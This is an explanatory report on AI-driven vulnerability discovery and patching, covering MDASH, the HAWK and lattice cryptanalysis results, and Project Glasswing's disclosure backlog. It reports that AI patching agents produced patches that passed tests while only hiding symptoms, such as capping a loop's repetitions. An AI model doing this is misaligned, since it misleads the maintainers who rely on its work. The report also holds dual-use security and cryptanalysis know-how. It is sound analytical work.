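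An input that crashes a program proves that a flaw exists, but the flaw may remain even after a patch stops that crash. Zhang and colleagues gave inputs that triggered flaws to two simple patching agents, both running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Two people then reviewed every patch that passed all the automatic tests. Of these patches, 38% from one agent and 46% from the other were wrong.

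Some of the wrong patches only hid the symptom. If a program got stuck in an endless loop, for example, an agent might limit the number of repetitions without fixing the cause. Other patches blocked one route to the flaw but missed another, or changed the program's behaviour in ways its tests didn't cover. The finalists' own accuracy ranged from 23% to 100%, and the more accurate teams tended to test each patch against several triggering inputs, fuzz the patched program for a while, or have a model criticise the patch. Maintainers may also struggle to keep up with all the patches they now need.

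### After the competition

DARPA set aside $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real software. By March 2026, the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite, and had earned $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. They had to adapt their systems first, for instance to write readable reports. The fourth-placed team's own page, FuzzingBrain, lists 62 discoveries, of which maintainers had confirmed 43 and patched 36. All seven systems are open source. Diecks (2026) announced in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that OpenSSF would take on OSS-CRS, a project from the competition that aims to make such systems easier to use.

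Some members of Team Atlanta went to Microsoft, where they helped build a system code-named MDASH. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes how it examines a body of code in five stages:

1. *Prepare.* MDASH indexes the code, studies past changes and works out where an attacker could supply input.
2. *Scan.* Specialised agents read the code and propose flaws, with their evidence.
3. *Validate.* Other agents argue for and against each proposal, in particular over whether an attacker could reach the flaw.
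4. *Remove duplicates.* MDASH merges proposals that describe the same flaw.
5. *Prove.* Where the type of flaw allows it, an agent builds an input and runs it to trigger the flaw.

MDASH has more than 100 agents and uses several models, partly because a second model may catch the first one's mistakes. Engineers can also add knowledge that no public model would have, such as the internal format of a Windows log file. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* describes a dedicated security model that now handles up to 90% of MDASH's tasks.

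In or shortly before May 2026, Microsoft patched 16 Windows vulnerabilities its engineers had found with MDASH, four of them critical. One was in the service that sets up encrypted connections, where two parts of the program could each release the same piece of memory. An attacker could have used this to take control of the machine without a password. The code responsible was spread over six files. The best evidence of a mistake was that the same job was done correctly elsewhere in the code, and a tool that looked at one file at a time would have missed the comparison.

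Microsoft also tested MDASH on a private driver that its staff had written flaws into for job interviews. MDASH found all 21 flaws and raised no false alarms. On old versions of two Windows components, it rediscovered 96% of 28 past vulnerabilities in one and all seven in the other. Microsoft notes that these results don't guarantee the same rate for new flaws.

CyberGym may be the most informative test, because Microsoft published an analysis of the failures. The test consists of 1,507 known vulnerabilities in open-source software. The system gets the source code and a short description of the flaw and has to produce an input that triggers it, so CyberGym measures the ability to prove a flaw more than to discover one. MDASH scored 88.45% in May. A month later, Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026) reported 96.5%, counting any crash as a success, even one caused by a different flaw.

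MDASH still failed 52 cases. It missed the flaw in 8, found it but wrongly rejected it as a false alarm in 10, and couldn't build a working input in 34. In one of the wrongly rejected cases, the scanning agent had written only that there was a risk if some clean-up code released the memory. GPT-5.5, a newer model, identified the line that released it, which gave the next agent a specific line to check. With newer models throughout, MDASH solved 23 of the 52. Microsoft says that proving flaws is the main bottleneck in real use as well.

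### Flaws that cause no crash

Some flaws can't go through the last stage. Suppose a shop's website shows customers their invoices, and a customer can see somebody else's by changing the number in the address. The program does exactly what its programmer wrote, without crashing or misusing its memory, but nobody wrote a check on who was asking. To recognise this kind of logic error, a tool needs information about what the program is supposed to allow, which the code may not contain.

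The line between the two groups is not sharp. If people can specify a forbidden outcome in advance, they can write a sanitiser for it. The AI Cyber Challenge included flaws that let an attacker run commands or reach files outside a permitted folder, and a program can watch for both. A general check for "this customer should not see that invoice" is much harder to write, because the rule differs between businesses.

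Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, has built a system that looks for these and other flaws. Its agents map the code, find the places where users can supply input, collect the relevant permission checks and propose flaws such as a missing check. Several agents then assess each proposal, and another combines the results. Help Net Security reports that the system found more than 100 serious flaws in two days during an investigation into stolen code. But a person first reviews the agents' account of what the software is and where its dangers lie, and consultants reproduce every flaw by hand before accepting it. The system produced tens of thousands of findings in ten months, so this checking can be a lot of work.

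Language models may add the most in finding logic errors, which fuzzers and older scanners rarely detect. Michael Brown of Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that automated tools can do more as AI gets better at understanding context. Statistics on discoveries don't settle whether logic errors are where the models add the most. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), half of the flaws that Google believes AI discovered would let an attacker run code on a remote machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google's researchers attribute this largely to people pointing the agents mostly at infrastructure and other sensitive code.

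Criminals also seem to have used AI to find a logic error. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) reported in May that this may be the first known case of criminals using AI to discover and exploit a zero-day. The flaw let attackers get around two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool. According to the Russian news site The Insider, Google described the flaw as an error of logic, and the attackers would still have needed a valid username and password. Google warned the tool's developers and believes it stopped the attack before it began.

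## Can AI discover new attacks as well as new bugs?

The flaws that AI tools found in SQLite, Chrome and Windows were bugs, or mistakes in particular programs, and a patch removed each one. A design can also be flawed. If an encryption method is flawed, every program that follows it correctly is too. Programmers can't patch the flaw away, and everyone who relies on the method may have to replace it.

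Cryptography is the best place to look for new attacks discovered by AI. Cryptographers publish their designs, estimate how much work it would take to break them and track the best known attacks, so researchers can check whether a new attack takes less work. Attackers usually avoid the mathematics. Cloudflare's *No, AI did not break post-quantum cryptography* (2023) compares this to guessing a door code from the worn buttons on the keypad, and describes direct breaks of established methods as extremely rare.

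Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview first found the usual kind of flaw, errors programmers had made when implementing sound methods in software. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that the model had also found weaknesses in cryptographic methods themselves. The most important was in HAWK, a candidate for a US standard, where the model's attack effectively halved key strength.

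### What halving a key's strength means

Cryptographers measure strength in bits. A method has n bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2ⁿ steps. Each extra bit doubles the work, so halving the number of bits does far more than halve the work. Suppose an attacker can perform a trillion steps a second:

| Strength | Steps | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | 2¹²⁸ | About 11 billion billion years |
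| 127 bits (half the work) | 2¹²⁷ | About 5 billion billion years |
| 64 bits (half the strength) | 2⁶⁴ | About 7 months |

Halving the strength reduces the work to its square root.

### HAWK

HAWK is a method for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message or a software update. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) explains that HAWK's designers, some of them at Leiden, meant it to withstand quantum computers. These machines use quantum physics to do certain calculations very quickly, and a large enough one could break most signature methods in use today. The US standards agency, NIST, called for new methods in 2022. HAWK passed two rounds of expert review over two years and had reached the third.

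HAWK's security depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Roughly, an attacker sees two descriptions of the same grid, one of them rotated, and has to work out the rotation. Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of symmetry in the grid would make an attack possible. Nobody knew whether HAWK's grid had such a symmetry that could be found efficiently until Mythos Preview found one.

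The model ran as a team of agents with access to mathematical software and published research. The person in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on matters such as keeping track of ideas. One agent rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, but another worked out how to use it. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model use.

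The Hacker News (2026) gives Anthropic's estimates for all three sizes of key:

| Version | Strength before | Strength after | Bits lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 64 bits | 38 bits | 26 |
| HAWK-512 | 150 bits | 108 bits | 42 |
| HAWK-1024 | 288 bits | 182 bits | 106 |

"Half" is therefore approximate. HAWK-256 is a weakened version that the designers provided as a challenge, and Anthropic's code recovers its keys in a few hours. Breaking the larger versions is still impractical. Even at a billion billion steps a second, 2¹⁰⁸ steps would take about 10 million years.

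The designers could have restored the lost strength by doubling the size of the keys, but that would have reduced HAWK's efficiency, which was its main attraction. They withdrew HAWK the next day, about 17 hours after the public announcement, according to the newsletter qtonicquantum. Anthropic had sent them the attack in June, so they had more than 17 hours to decide.

The attack's novelty is debatable. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that the attack used no fundamentally new mathematics and extended tools that specialists already knew. People have also broken candidates late in the process. An earlier candidate, SIKE, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop. The change seems to be that someone without specialist knowledge could direct the search, for less than many research projects cost.

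### Attacks that nobody can run

Anthropic's second result concerned AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. The version with 128-bit keys scrambles data in 10 rounds, and researchers attack shortened versions to learn how much safety margin the full cipher has. Mythos Preview sped up the best attack of its type on the 7-round version by a factor of 200–800. The attack is still far from practical, because the attacker must get the defender to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing.

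Anyone can easily check a HAWK attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the key, much as a crash confirms a software flaw. The AES attack exists only on paper. The model developed it in a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Green considers checking the main bottleneck, because models are better at producing convincing results than correct ones. A computer-checked proof helps, but an expert may still have to confirm that the theorem means what people think it means.

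Some of the later attacks can be run in practice. Anthropic reports one on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices whose full version remains unbroken. The best earlier attack needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages, while the new one needs fewer than 2³⁰ encrypted messages and takes less than an hour on a desktop computer.

### The RSA records

RSA, a much older method, depends on the difficulty of factoring, or splitting a very large number into the two primes that produce it. In 2020 a team factored an 829-bit number from a public list of challenges. The work was spread over tens of thousands of machines and would have taken a single processor core 2,700 years, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020).

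Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number in September 2026. Cognition's Devin agents helped move the heaviest calculations in CADO-NFS, the free software behind the 2020 factoring record, to graphics processors (GPUs), according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. The job took about 4,900 GPU-days and would have cost around $414,000. Later that month, Steve Weis of Anthropic used Claude to help factor an 896-bit number. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reports that this took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips.

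These were impressive feats of engineering, but the attack was old. Lu estimated that the changes cut the computation in the longest stage by a factor of about ten, or a little over three bits of strength. By comparison, the HAWK attack took 42 bits off HAWK-512. An RSA key is also much weaker than its length suggests. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, estimates that an 862-bit key has about 74 bits of security, while the usual estimate for the commonly used 2,048-bit keys is 112. By these estimates, breaking a 2,048-bit key would take around 275 billion times as much work.

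At about the same time, researchers in San Diego and Nancy found a new attack on RSA that forges signatures without factoring the key. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* reports that the attack lowers the strength of 1,024-bit keys from 80 bits to 65, and of 2,048-bit keys from 112 to 90. The attacker needs a device that will apply the secret key to an enormous number of chosen inputs without padding, the extra data that most systems add before signing. Xakep's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026) reports that the researchers wrote all their code by hand, without AI.

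Google DeepMind's agents then worked on the problem with researchers from the same two institutions. They showed that one kind of padding gives no protection if the attacker controls about half or more of the block of data to be signed. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) reports a 1,600-fold improvement (between 10 and 11 bits) on the best known attack for 1,024-bit keys. This was a mathematical advance as well as a faster program, but it doesn't threaten keys of 2,048 bits or more.

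### The lattice papers

The methods due to replace RSA depend heavily on lattices. Two of NIST's new standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes them efficient. An attacker might exploit that regularity.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers reporting results from an internal Claude model. One described a method that could let a quantum computer solve some structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which means the work grows much more slowly with problem size than it would for an exponential attack. The new method may still be slower at any particular size.

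Suppose an old attack on a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ steps, and a new one takes 2 to the power (log₂ n)³. These formulas are invented, but they show the effect:

| Size n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ steps | 2⁵¹² steps |
| 65,536 | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ steps | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps |

The new attack is far better on the large problem and far worse on the small one.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 outside cryptographers, found that the attack was real but did not threaten encryption at the sizes people use. According to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*, the panel judged that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not come close to breaking the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The new method works better when designers enlarge each block of structure in the lattice, but these standards keep the blocks at a fixed size and add more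 of them. The panel expects improvements to the attack soon.

This result has a better claim to novelty than the HAWK result. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), a researcher who had reviewed it said it was theoretically surprising. Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones. Failed attacks can also be reassuring, but only if outsiders know how hard someone tried. The panel therefore asked AI companies to publish what they had attempted, which systems had withstood the attacks and how much effort they had made.

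Anthropic's handling of the release drew criticism. It had shown the results to some of the panel on 16 November, and during the two weeks of secrecy rumours spread that an AI company had broken RSA. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a draft, asked why people like him were left to reassure the public. His complaint seems fair, since a short statement that the papers did not affect RSA would have given attackers very little.

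### The withheld weaknesses

A more serious discovery lay behind the rumours. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and were withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards (designed to resist quantum computers) and were not an immediate threat to the public.

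The companies have not named the affected algorithms. Gongora's *Digital security* reports that Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who said he had been briefed, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common basis for encryption, was affected. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has given some outside confirmation. CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports that the centre's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and "valid" and said it concerned algorithms in current use.

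NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and would publish a faster timetable for retiring the older ones. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* notes that NIST gave no new dates. The NCSC kept its existing targets of 2031 for high-priority systems and 2035 for the rest. Whitehouse called these targets sufficient but urged organisations that could move faster to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027. This may be easier for them than for a railway or a hospital, but their schedule hardly suggests that 2035 is early enough for everyone.

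### When discovery protects people

HAWK was close to the ideal case. Nobody depended on it, other signature methods were available, and its designers learned of the attack before the public did. The main loss was the designers' work. If the same attack had appeared ten years after adoption, organisations would have had to replace HAWK in every product that used it.

The withheld weaknesses are in methods already in use, so it matters a great deal that replacements exist. By October 2025 most of the human traffic reaching Cloudflare used post-quantum encryption, according to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025), and Whitehouse puts the share of UK internet traffic at around 70%. The remaining traffic will be harder to convert. Equifax failed to install one patch on one portal in two months, and this migration involves nearly every program that communicates over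 the internet. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* adds that some hardware checks software updates with signature methods that may be impossible to change after purchase.

Replacing an encryption scheme also comes too late to protect messages that an attacker has already copied. The attacker can keep the encrypted copies and read them once a method of breaking the old encryption becomes available. Replacing a signature scheme can still prevent future forgeries.

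If structured lattices failed as well, the position would be much worse. The signature standard SLH-DSA uses a different kind of mathematics, so the lattice attack doesn't affect it. But Steven Murdoch of University College London told The Straits Times that lattice methods in general had "no obvious replacement". The panel recommended hybrids, which combine methods with different foundations so that an attacker has to break both. Many hybrids pair a new lattice method with an older one, though, and if the older one is among the methods with withheld weaknesses, the hybrid's security may depend mostly on the lattice method.

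OpenAI and Anthropic also cannot be sure whether an intelligence agency or another laboratory found the weaknesses first. Keeping the weaknesses secret gives defenders time only if nobody hostile already knows about them, and rivals can learn from the announcement that there is something to find.

OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, reportedly told staff to stop using its models to attack encryption because a breakthrough could "melt the internet", according to The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*. The MIT cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan disagrees. He told NPR that people with the best models should be encouraged to try, because only such attempts can make cryptography more trustworthy. Stopping would leave the flaws for others to find, but a company that continues may end up with a working attack on systems that people can't yet replace, and would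 have to keep it from being stolen.

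## Does finding more flaws make software safer?

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it and users install the repair. AI has made finding flaws much faster, but people still do much of the checking, repairing and installing. If they can't keep up, the main result may be a longer list of known flaws.

### Backlogs and exposure

A team that learns of 50 flaws a week and repairs 20 adds 30 to its backlog each week. After a year the backlog is 1,560 flaws, and a new flaw at the end of the queue will wait 78 weeks for repair. Finding twice as many flaws wouldn't increase the number of repairs, so it would help only if the team could identify the most dangerous flaws and repair those first.

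The risk from any one flaw depends on how long it stays open. If attackers find and use it at a rate of h a day, the chance that they have done so after T days is

1 − e^(−hT)

At a rate of 0.5% a day, the chance is about 3% after a week and 19% after 43 days.

The attack rate usually rises when a patch comes out, because attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program. Discovery therefore replaces a long period of low risk with a short period of high risk. The table shows the chance of an attack through a flaw that would otherwise stay hidden for ten years. It uses invented rates of 2% a year before the patch (20% if attackers search ten times as fast) and 0.5% a day after it. It also assumes that defenders who find the flaw take 90 days to release a patch.

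| | Attackers search slowly | Attackers search ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders never find the flaw | 18% | 86% |
| They find it, and users install the patch after 43 days | 20% | 23% |
| They find it, and users install the patch after 7 days | 4% | 8% |

Even an organisation that takes 43 days to install patches benefits greatly from the discovery if attackers search quickly, though it gains nothing if they search slowly. The case for looking for flaws therefore gets stronger as attackers get better tools, but how much an organisation benefits depends on how fast it patches.

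### When more searching favours defenders

The model of software vulnerabilities in Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) suggests that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the added investment favours attackers at first and defenders later. Attackers benefit early because two sides that search very little seldom find the same flaws, so most of what an attacker finds is still unpatched. Once both search very thoroughly, defenders have already found nearly everything an attacker could use.

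A simplified version shows the effect. Suppose a program has ten flaws, each side has a probability p of finding each one, and defenders repair a share r of the flaws they find. The average number of flaws that attackers can use is

10 × p × (1 − rp)

| Share that defenders repair | p = 10% | p = 50% | p = 90% | p = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.9 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
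| 10% | 1.0 | 4.8 | 8.2 | 8.9 |

In the first row the number rises and then falls, as Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument implies, but in the other two it never falls. The turning point is at p = 1/(2r), which is below 100% only if defenders repair more than half of what they find. The two sides don't have to invest equally, so real defenders can do better by searching first or searching harder. But a defender who finds every flaw but repairs few of them gets very little protection from the search.

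### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 because it expected other companies to soon have models as capable as Claude Mythos Preview and wanted defenders to search for flaws first. Around 50 partners used Mythos Preview on their own software. Anthropic also used it to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. People outside the programme can measure only the open-source part, because partners often fix their own products without saying how they found the flaw.

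Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

In the open-source projects, the model had produced 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Outside security firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 of those 6,202, with the firms checking most of them. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but rated only 1,094 (62.4%) high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, the people who look after the code, and the maintainers had patched 75.

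One of the patched flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that runs on billions of devices. An attacker could have used the flaw to forge a certificate and put up a fake bank website that looked genuine. Fixing one flaw like this may improve security more than fixing hundreds of minor ones.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers normally have 90 days before the details of a flaw become public, and much of that time remained. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing the fix, so Anthropic has to search for the patches itself. More worryingly, maintainers were short of time, and some had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

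The first reason should have mattered less by the autumn. Anthropic's (2026) dashboard, last updated on 2 November, covers flaws of every severity. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, and eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* preserve the figures from May.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
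| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week over this period, while maintainers patched about 23. At that patching rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the flaws already reported, even if Anthropic sent no more. Some of these reports are probably mistaken, because 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside check. Maintainers can close mistaken reports quickly, but the backlog has still roughly tripled.

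The 90 days for all 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May had ended by late August. Even if all 629 known patches were for flaws in that group, maintainers would have patched only 39% of it, which is below the half that defenders need in the simplified model. The true share could be higher if Anthropic missed many patches or if many of the early reports were duplicates.

### The argument over the numbers

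Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's figures in September for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. Garrity used Anthropic's public ledger, which has an entry for each flaw that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Most entries contain little more than a hash of the details, which lets outsiders confirm later that the details haven't been changed. The ledger marked only 202 flaws as fixed, while the dashboard showed 421.

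By November the difference had grown, with 217 patches in the ledger and 629 on the dashboard. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) used the ledger and concluded that the programme had added nearly 12,000 findings in two months but only 15 fixes. The dashboard's count of patches rose by 208 over about the same time.

In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) compared the two sources and found that the dashboard counts every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. This seems the better measure. VulnCheck itself has found 442 entries crediting Anthropic in CVE, the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, which also suggests 217 is too low. But even the higher figure is only 12% of the flaws Anthropic has reported.

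VulnCheck also misread the duplicates in the ledger, which rose from two in September to well over 1,600 in November. It took the rise as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of the company's own findings. Anthropic says it had already reported many of these duplicates, which is a different problem, because some maintainers must have spent time on the same flaw twice.

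VulnCheck's criticism of the severity ratings holds up better. Of the flaws that both the model and the maintainers rated, the model rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers may have reasons to play down flaws in their own software, but in May the firms that Anthropic hired also disagreed with many of the model's ratings. Teams with long backlogs use these ratings to decide what to fix first, and the ratings are almost no help when they mark nine flaws in ten as urgent.

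Anthropic now says that 94.2% of the 6,376 findings checked by outside firms are real. Those are about 17% of all the findings, and Anthropic asks the firms to prioritize the serious ones, so the rate among the other 83% could be very different. The 94.2% also includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix, for example because an attacker couldn't normally reach that part of the code.

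In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. His complaint about patches still stands, but his complaint about details has been partly answered. By November the dashboard named the project and the type of flaw for more than 90 entries in the public catalogue, including flaws in Linux, OpenSSL and FreeBSD.

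Everyone who disputes these figures has some stake in the matter. VulnCheck's posts end by advertising its products, Anthropic sells the model, and Cornelißen runs a small service that uses AI to look for flaws. But the arithmetic can be checked against the dashboard, so their motives matter less than they would for a figure that only one company can see.

### Where the 129,000 comes from

Accounts of Glasswing often cite a much larger number, 129,000 verified vulnerabilities. An editorial in the Times Leader, for instance, says the project found that many between April and July. The figure comes from Anthropic's announcement of 6 October. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* says it came from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) puts the number of partners at 33.

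It therefore counts something quite different from the dashboard:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 129,000 | Flaws that 33 partners said they had verified, April to July |
| 37,966 | Candidates from Anthropic's own scans of open-source software, mostly unchecked |
| 6,009 | Candidates that outside firms confirmed |
| 5,087 | Flaws that Anthropic reported to maintainers |
| 629 | Reported flaws for which maintainers released a patch |
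| 217 | Flaws that the ledger marks as fixed |

In the same announcement, Anthropic said its own scans found 5,500 flaws between April and October, close to the dashboard's count of confirmed flaws. Together, the two sources had accounted for more than 33,000 flaws of high or critical severity and more than 9,300 patches.

Nobody outside the partner organisations can check the count of 129,000 verified flaws, and each organisation may have verified flaws to a different standard. Anthropic thinks the real impact is at least five times as large because so few partners answered the survey. That is possible, but the partners that responded may have been those with the most to report. The 9,300 patches are more useful evidence. They amount to about one for every 14 flaws, although one patch can fix several flaws and some partners may have released more patches since.

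### The work that falls on maintainers

Anthropic has described human checking as its bottleneck. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes the OSS Scanner, a service Anthropic began offering in October that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. By then, Anthropic had already sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything. This moves the checking to maintainers, with their agreement, but doesn't reduce the work.

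The curl project's experience suggests how much work checking reported flaws can be. In May its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received a report of five Mythos findings that it described as confirmed. Hours of checking showed that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a low-severity vulnerability. Root.cz's *Mythos odhalil 23 000 zranitelností v tisícovce projektů, tvrdí Anthropic* quotes Stenberg's view that the excitement over the model was mainly marketing.

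A later batch of 45 reports went a little better. Curl has published 34 of them, of which it had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities, and not yet assessed nine. So about a quarter of the reports it had assessed were real. Curl is probably a hard case, because people have been searching its code with good tools for years, and a neglected project might have far more flaws to find. Outside firms had not filtered these reports, so the results can't be compared directly with the 94.2%, but they do show why nobody should apply that percentage to unchecked findings.

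Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public issues. Cornelißen attributes this to what the project called an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. Maintainers no longer have to handle minor flaws in secret, but attackers can now see those flaws before a fix exists.

Sending fewer, better reports seems to help. Cornelißen's own service checks every finding and includes a way to reproduce it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. That is a much higher share than for Anthropic's reports, though Anthropic's total is far larger and these maintainers may have had more time to spare.

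Checking may also get cheaper. The Times Leader editorial mentions a Microsoft tool that took about 22 minutes and $3.60 to verify each suspected flaw in Linux. Anthropic has promised $4 million in donations to open-source security groups and, in August, announced a further $35 million in credits for its models. Organisations can use the credits to write patches and automate checks, but not to pay a volunteer to decide whether a patch will break something else.

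Pressure on maintainers is likely to increase. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to cut the time before it publishes serious flaws to 30 days from January 2027. A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers are likely to find the same flaws soon. But if a project can't produce a patch in 30 days, attackers get the details before the flaw is fixed.

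### Which fixes reached users?

Organisations have done much better when they searched code they owned. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. This is some of the best evidence of a benefit, because the same organisation found the flaws, fixed them and shipped the fixes, and browsers usually update themselves. The evidence would be stronger if it included how many of the 271 an attacker could have used.

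Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after its launch, using a less capable model than Mythos. Anthropic says patching was faster than in open source largely because companies were fixing their own code. It also reports fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. If the figures are right, these flaws were actually fixed, but the figures don't show how serious they were.

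CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) reports that Microsoft's July 2026 update addressed 622 vulnerabilities, up from the previous record of 206 set a month earlier. These figures count finished patches, so they show more than a count of candidate flaws would. However, customers still had to test and install the patches. A large update can take longer to test, which would leave customers exposed to every flaw in it for longer.

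NOVA, a system from the security company Palo Alto Networks, is the clearest case of finding flaws without a benefit that outsiders can check. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) reports that NOVA found 14,090 vulnerabilities in 3,915 open-source projects in two months. The company said it had confirmed each one with its own automated checks, but it hadn't named any affected projects or published any entries in the public vulnerability catalogue. It says it is working with maintainers on fixes.

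Only 85 of NOVA's findings matched a flaw on public record, and other people published most of those two to eight weeks after NOVA found them. This suggests that at least some of the findings are real and that other people were rediscovering very few of them, at least in public. If attackers also rediscover few, slow repair does less harm than the size of the backlog implies. But attackers don't publish what they find, and they probably look harder at some programs than others.

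### What attackers have used

Attackers have exploited few of the flaws found with AI, which suggests that AI is not mainly a source of new weaknesses for them to use. VulnCheck identified 1,061 vulnerabilities made public in the first half of 2026 that people had found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (Garrity, 2026) gives a rate of 1.4% for vulnerabilities in general. Of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic by November, attackers had exploited two.

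These figures are evidence against the fear that publishing AI's discoveries would quickly cause a wave of attacks. They are weaker evidence on whether finding the flaws made software safer, since they don't show whether a flaw went unused because defenders patched it in time or because no attacker would ever have wanted it. The study also ended in June, when Glasswing was less than three months old.

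Google's analysis covers January 2025 to August 2026. The number of vulnerabilities published each month more than doubled during 2026, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Help Net Security reports that attackers had exploited only 0.23% of the year's total. Google's rate is lower than VulnCheck's partly because Google recorded far fewer exploited flaws, 141 in eight months against VulnCheck's 495 in six, so the two percentages aren't comparable.

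The percentage of flaws that attackers exploit can also fall without anyone being safer. If the number of published flaws doubles and attackers exploit as many as before, the percentage halves. Attackers actually exploited more, an average of 18 flaws a month in 2026 compared with 10.5 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). Zero-days rose less, from eight a month to 11, although there were 22 in August alone.

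Most of the growth came from flaws that already had a patch. Greig (2026), in *Google*, quotes the researchers as suggesting that attackers may be using AI to compare versions of a program and turn published fixes into exploits. In the first model's terms, attackers may not be finding many more hidden flaws, but the rate at which they exploit a flaw after it is patched is rising.

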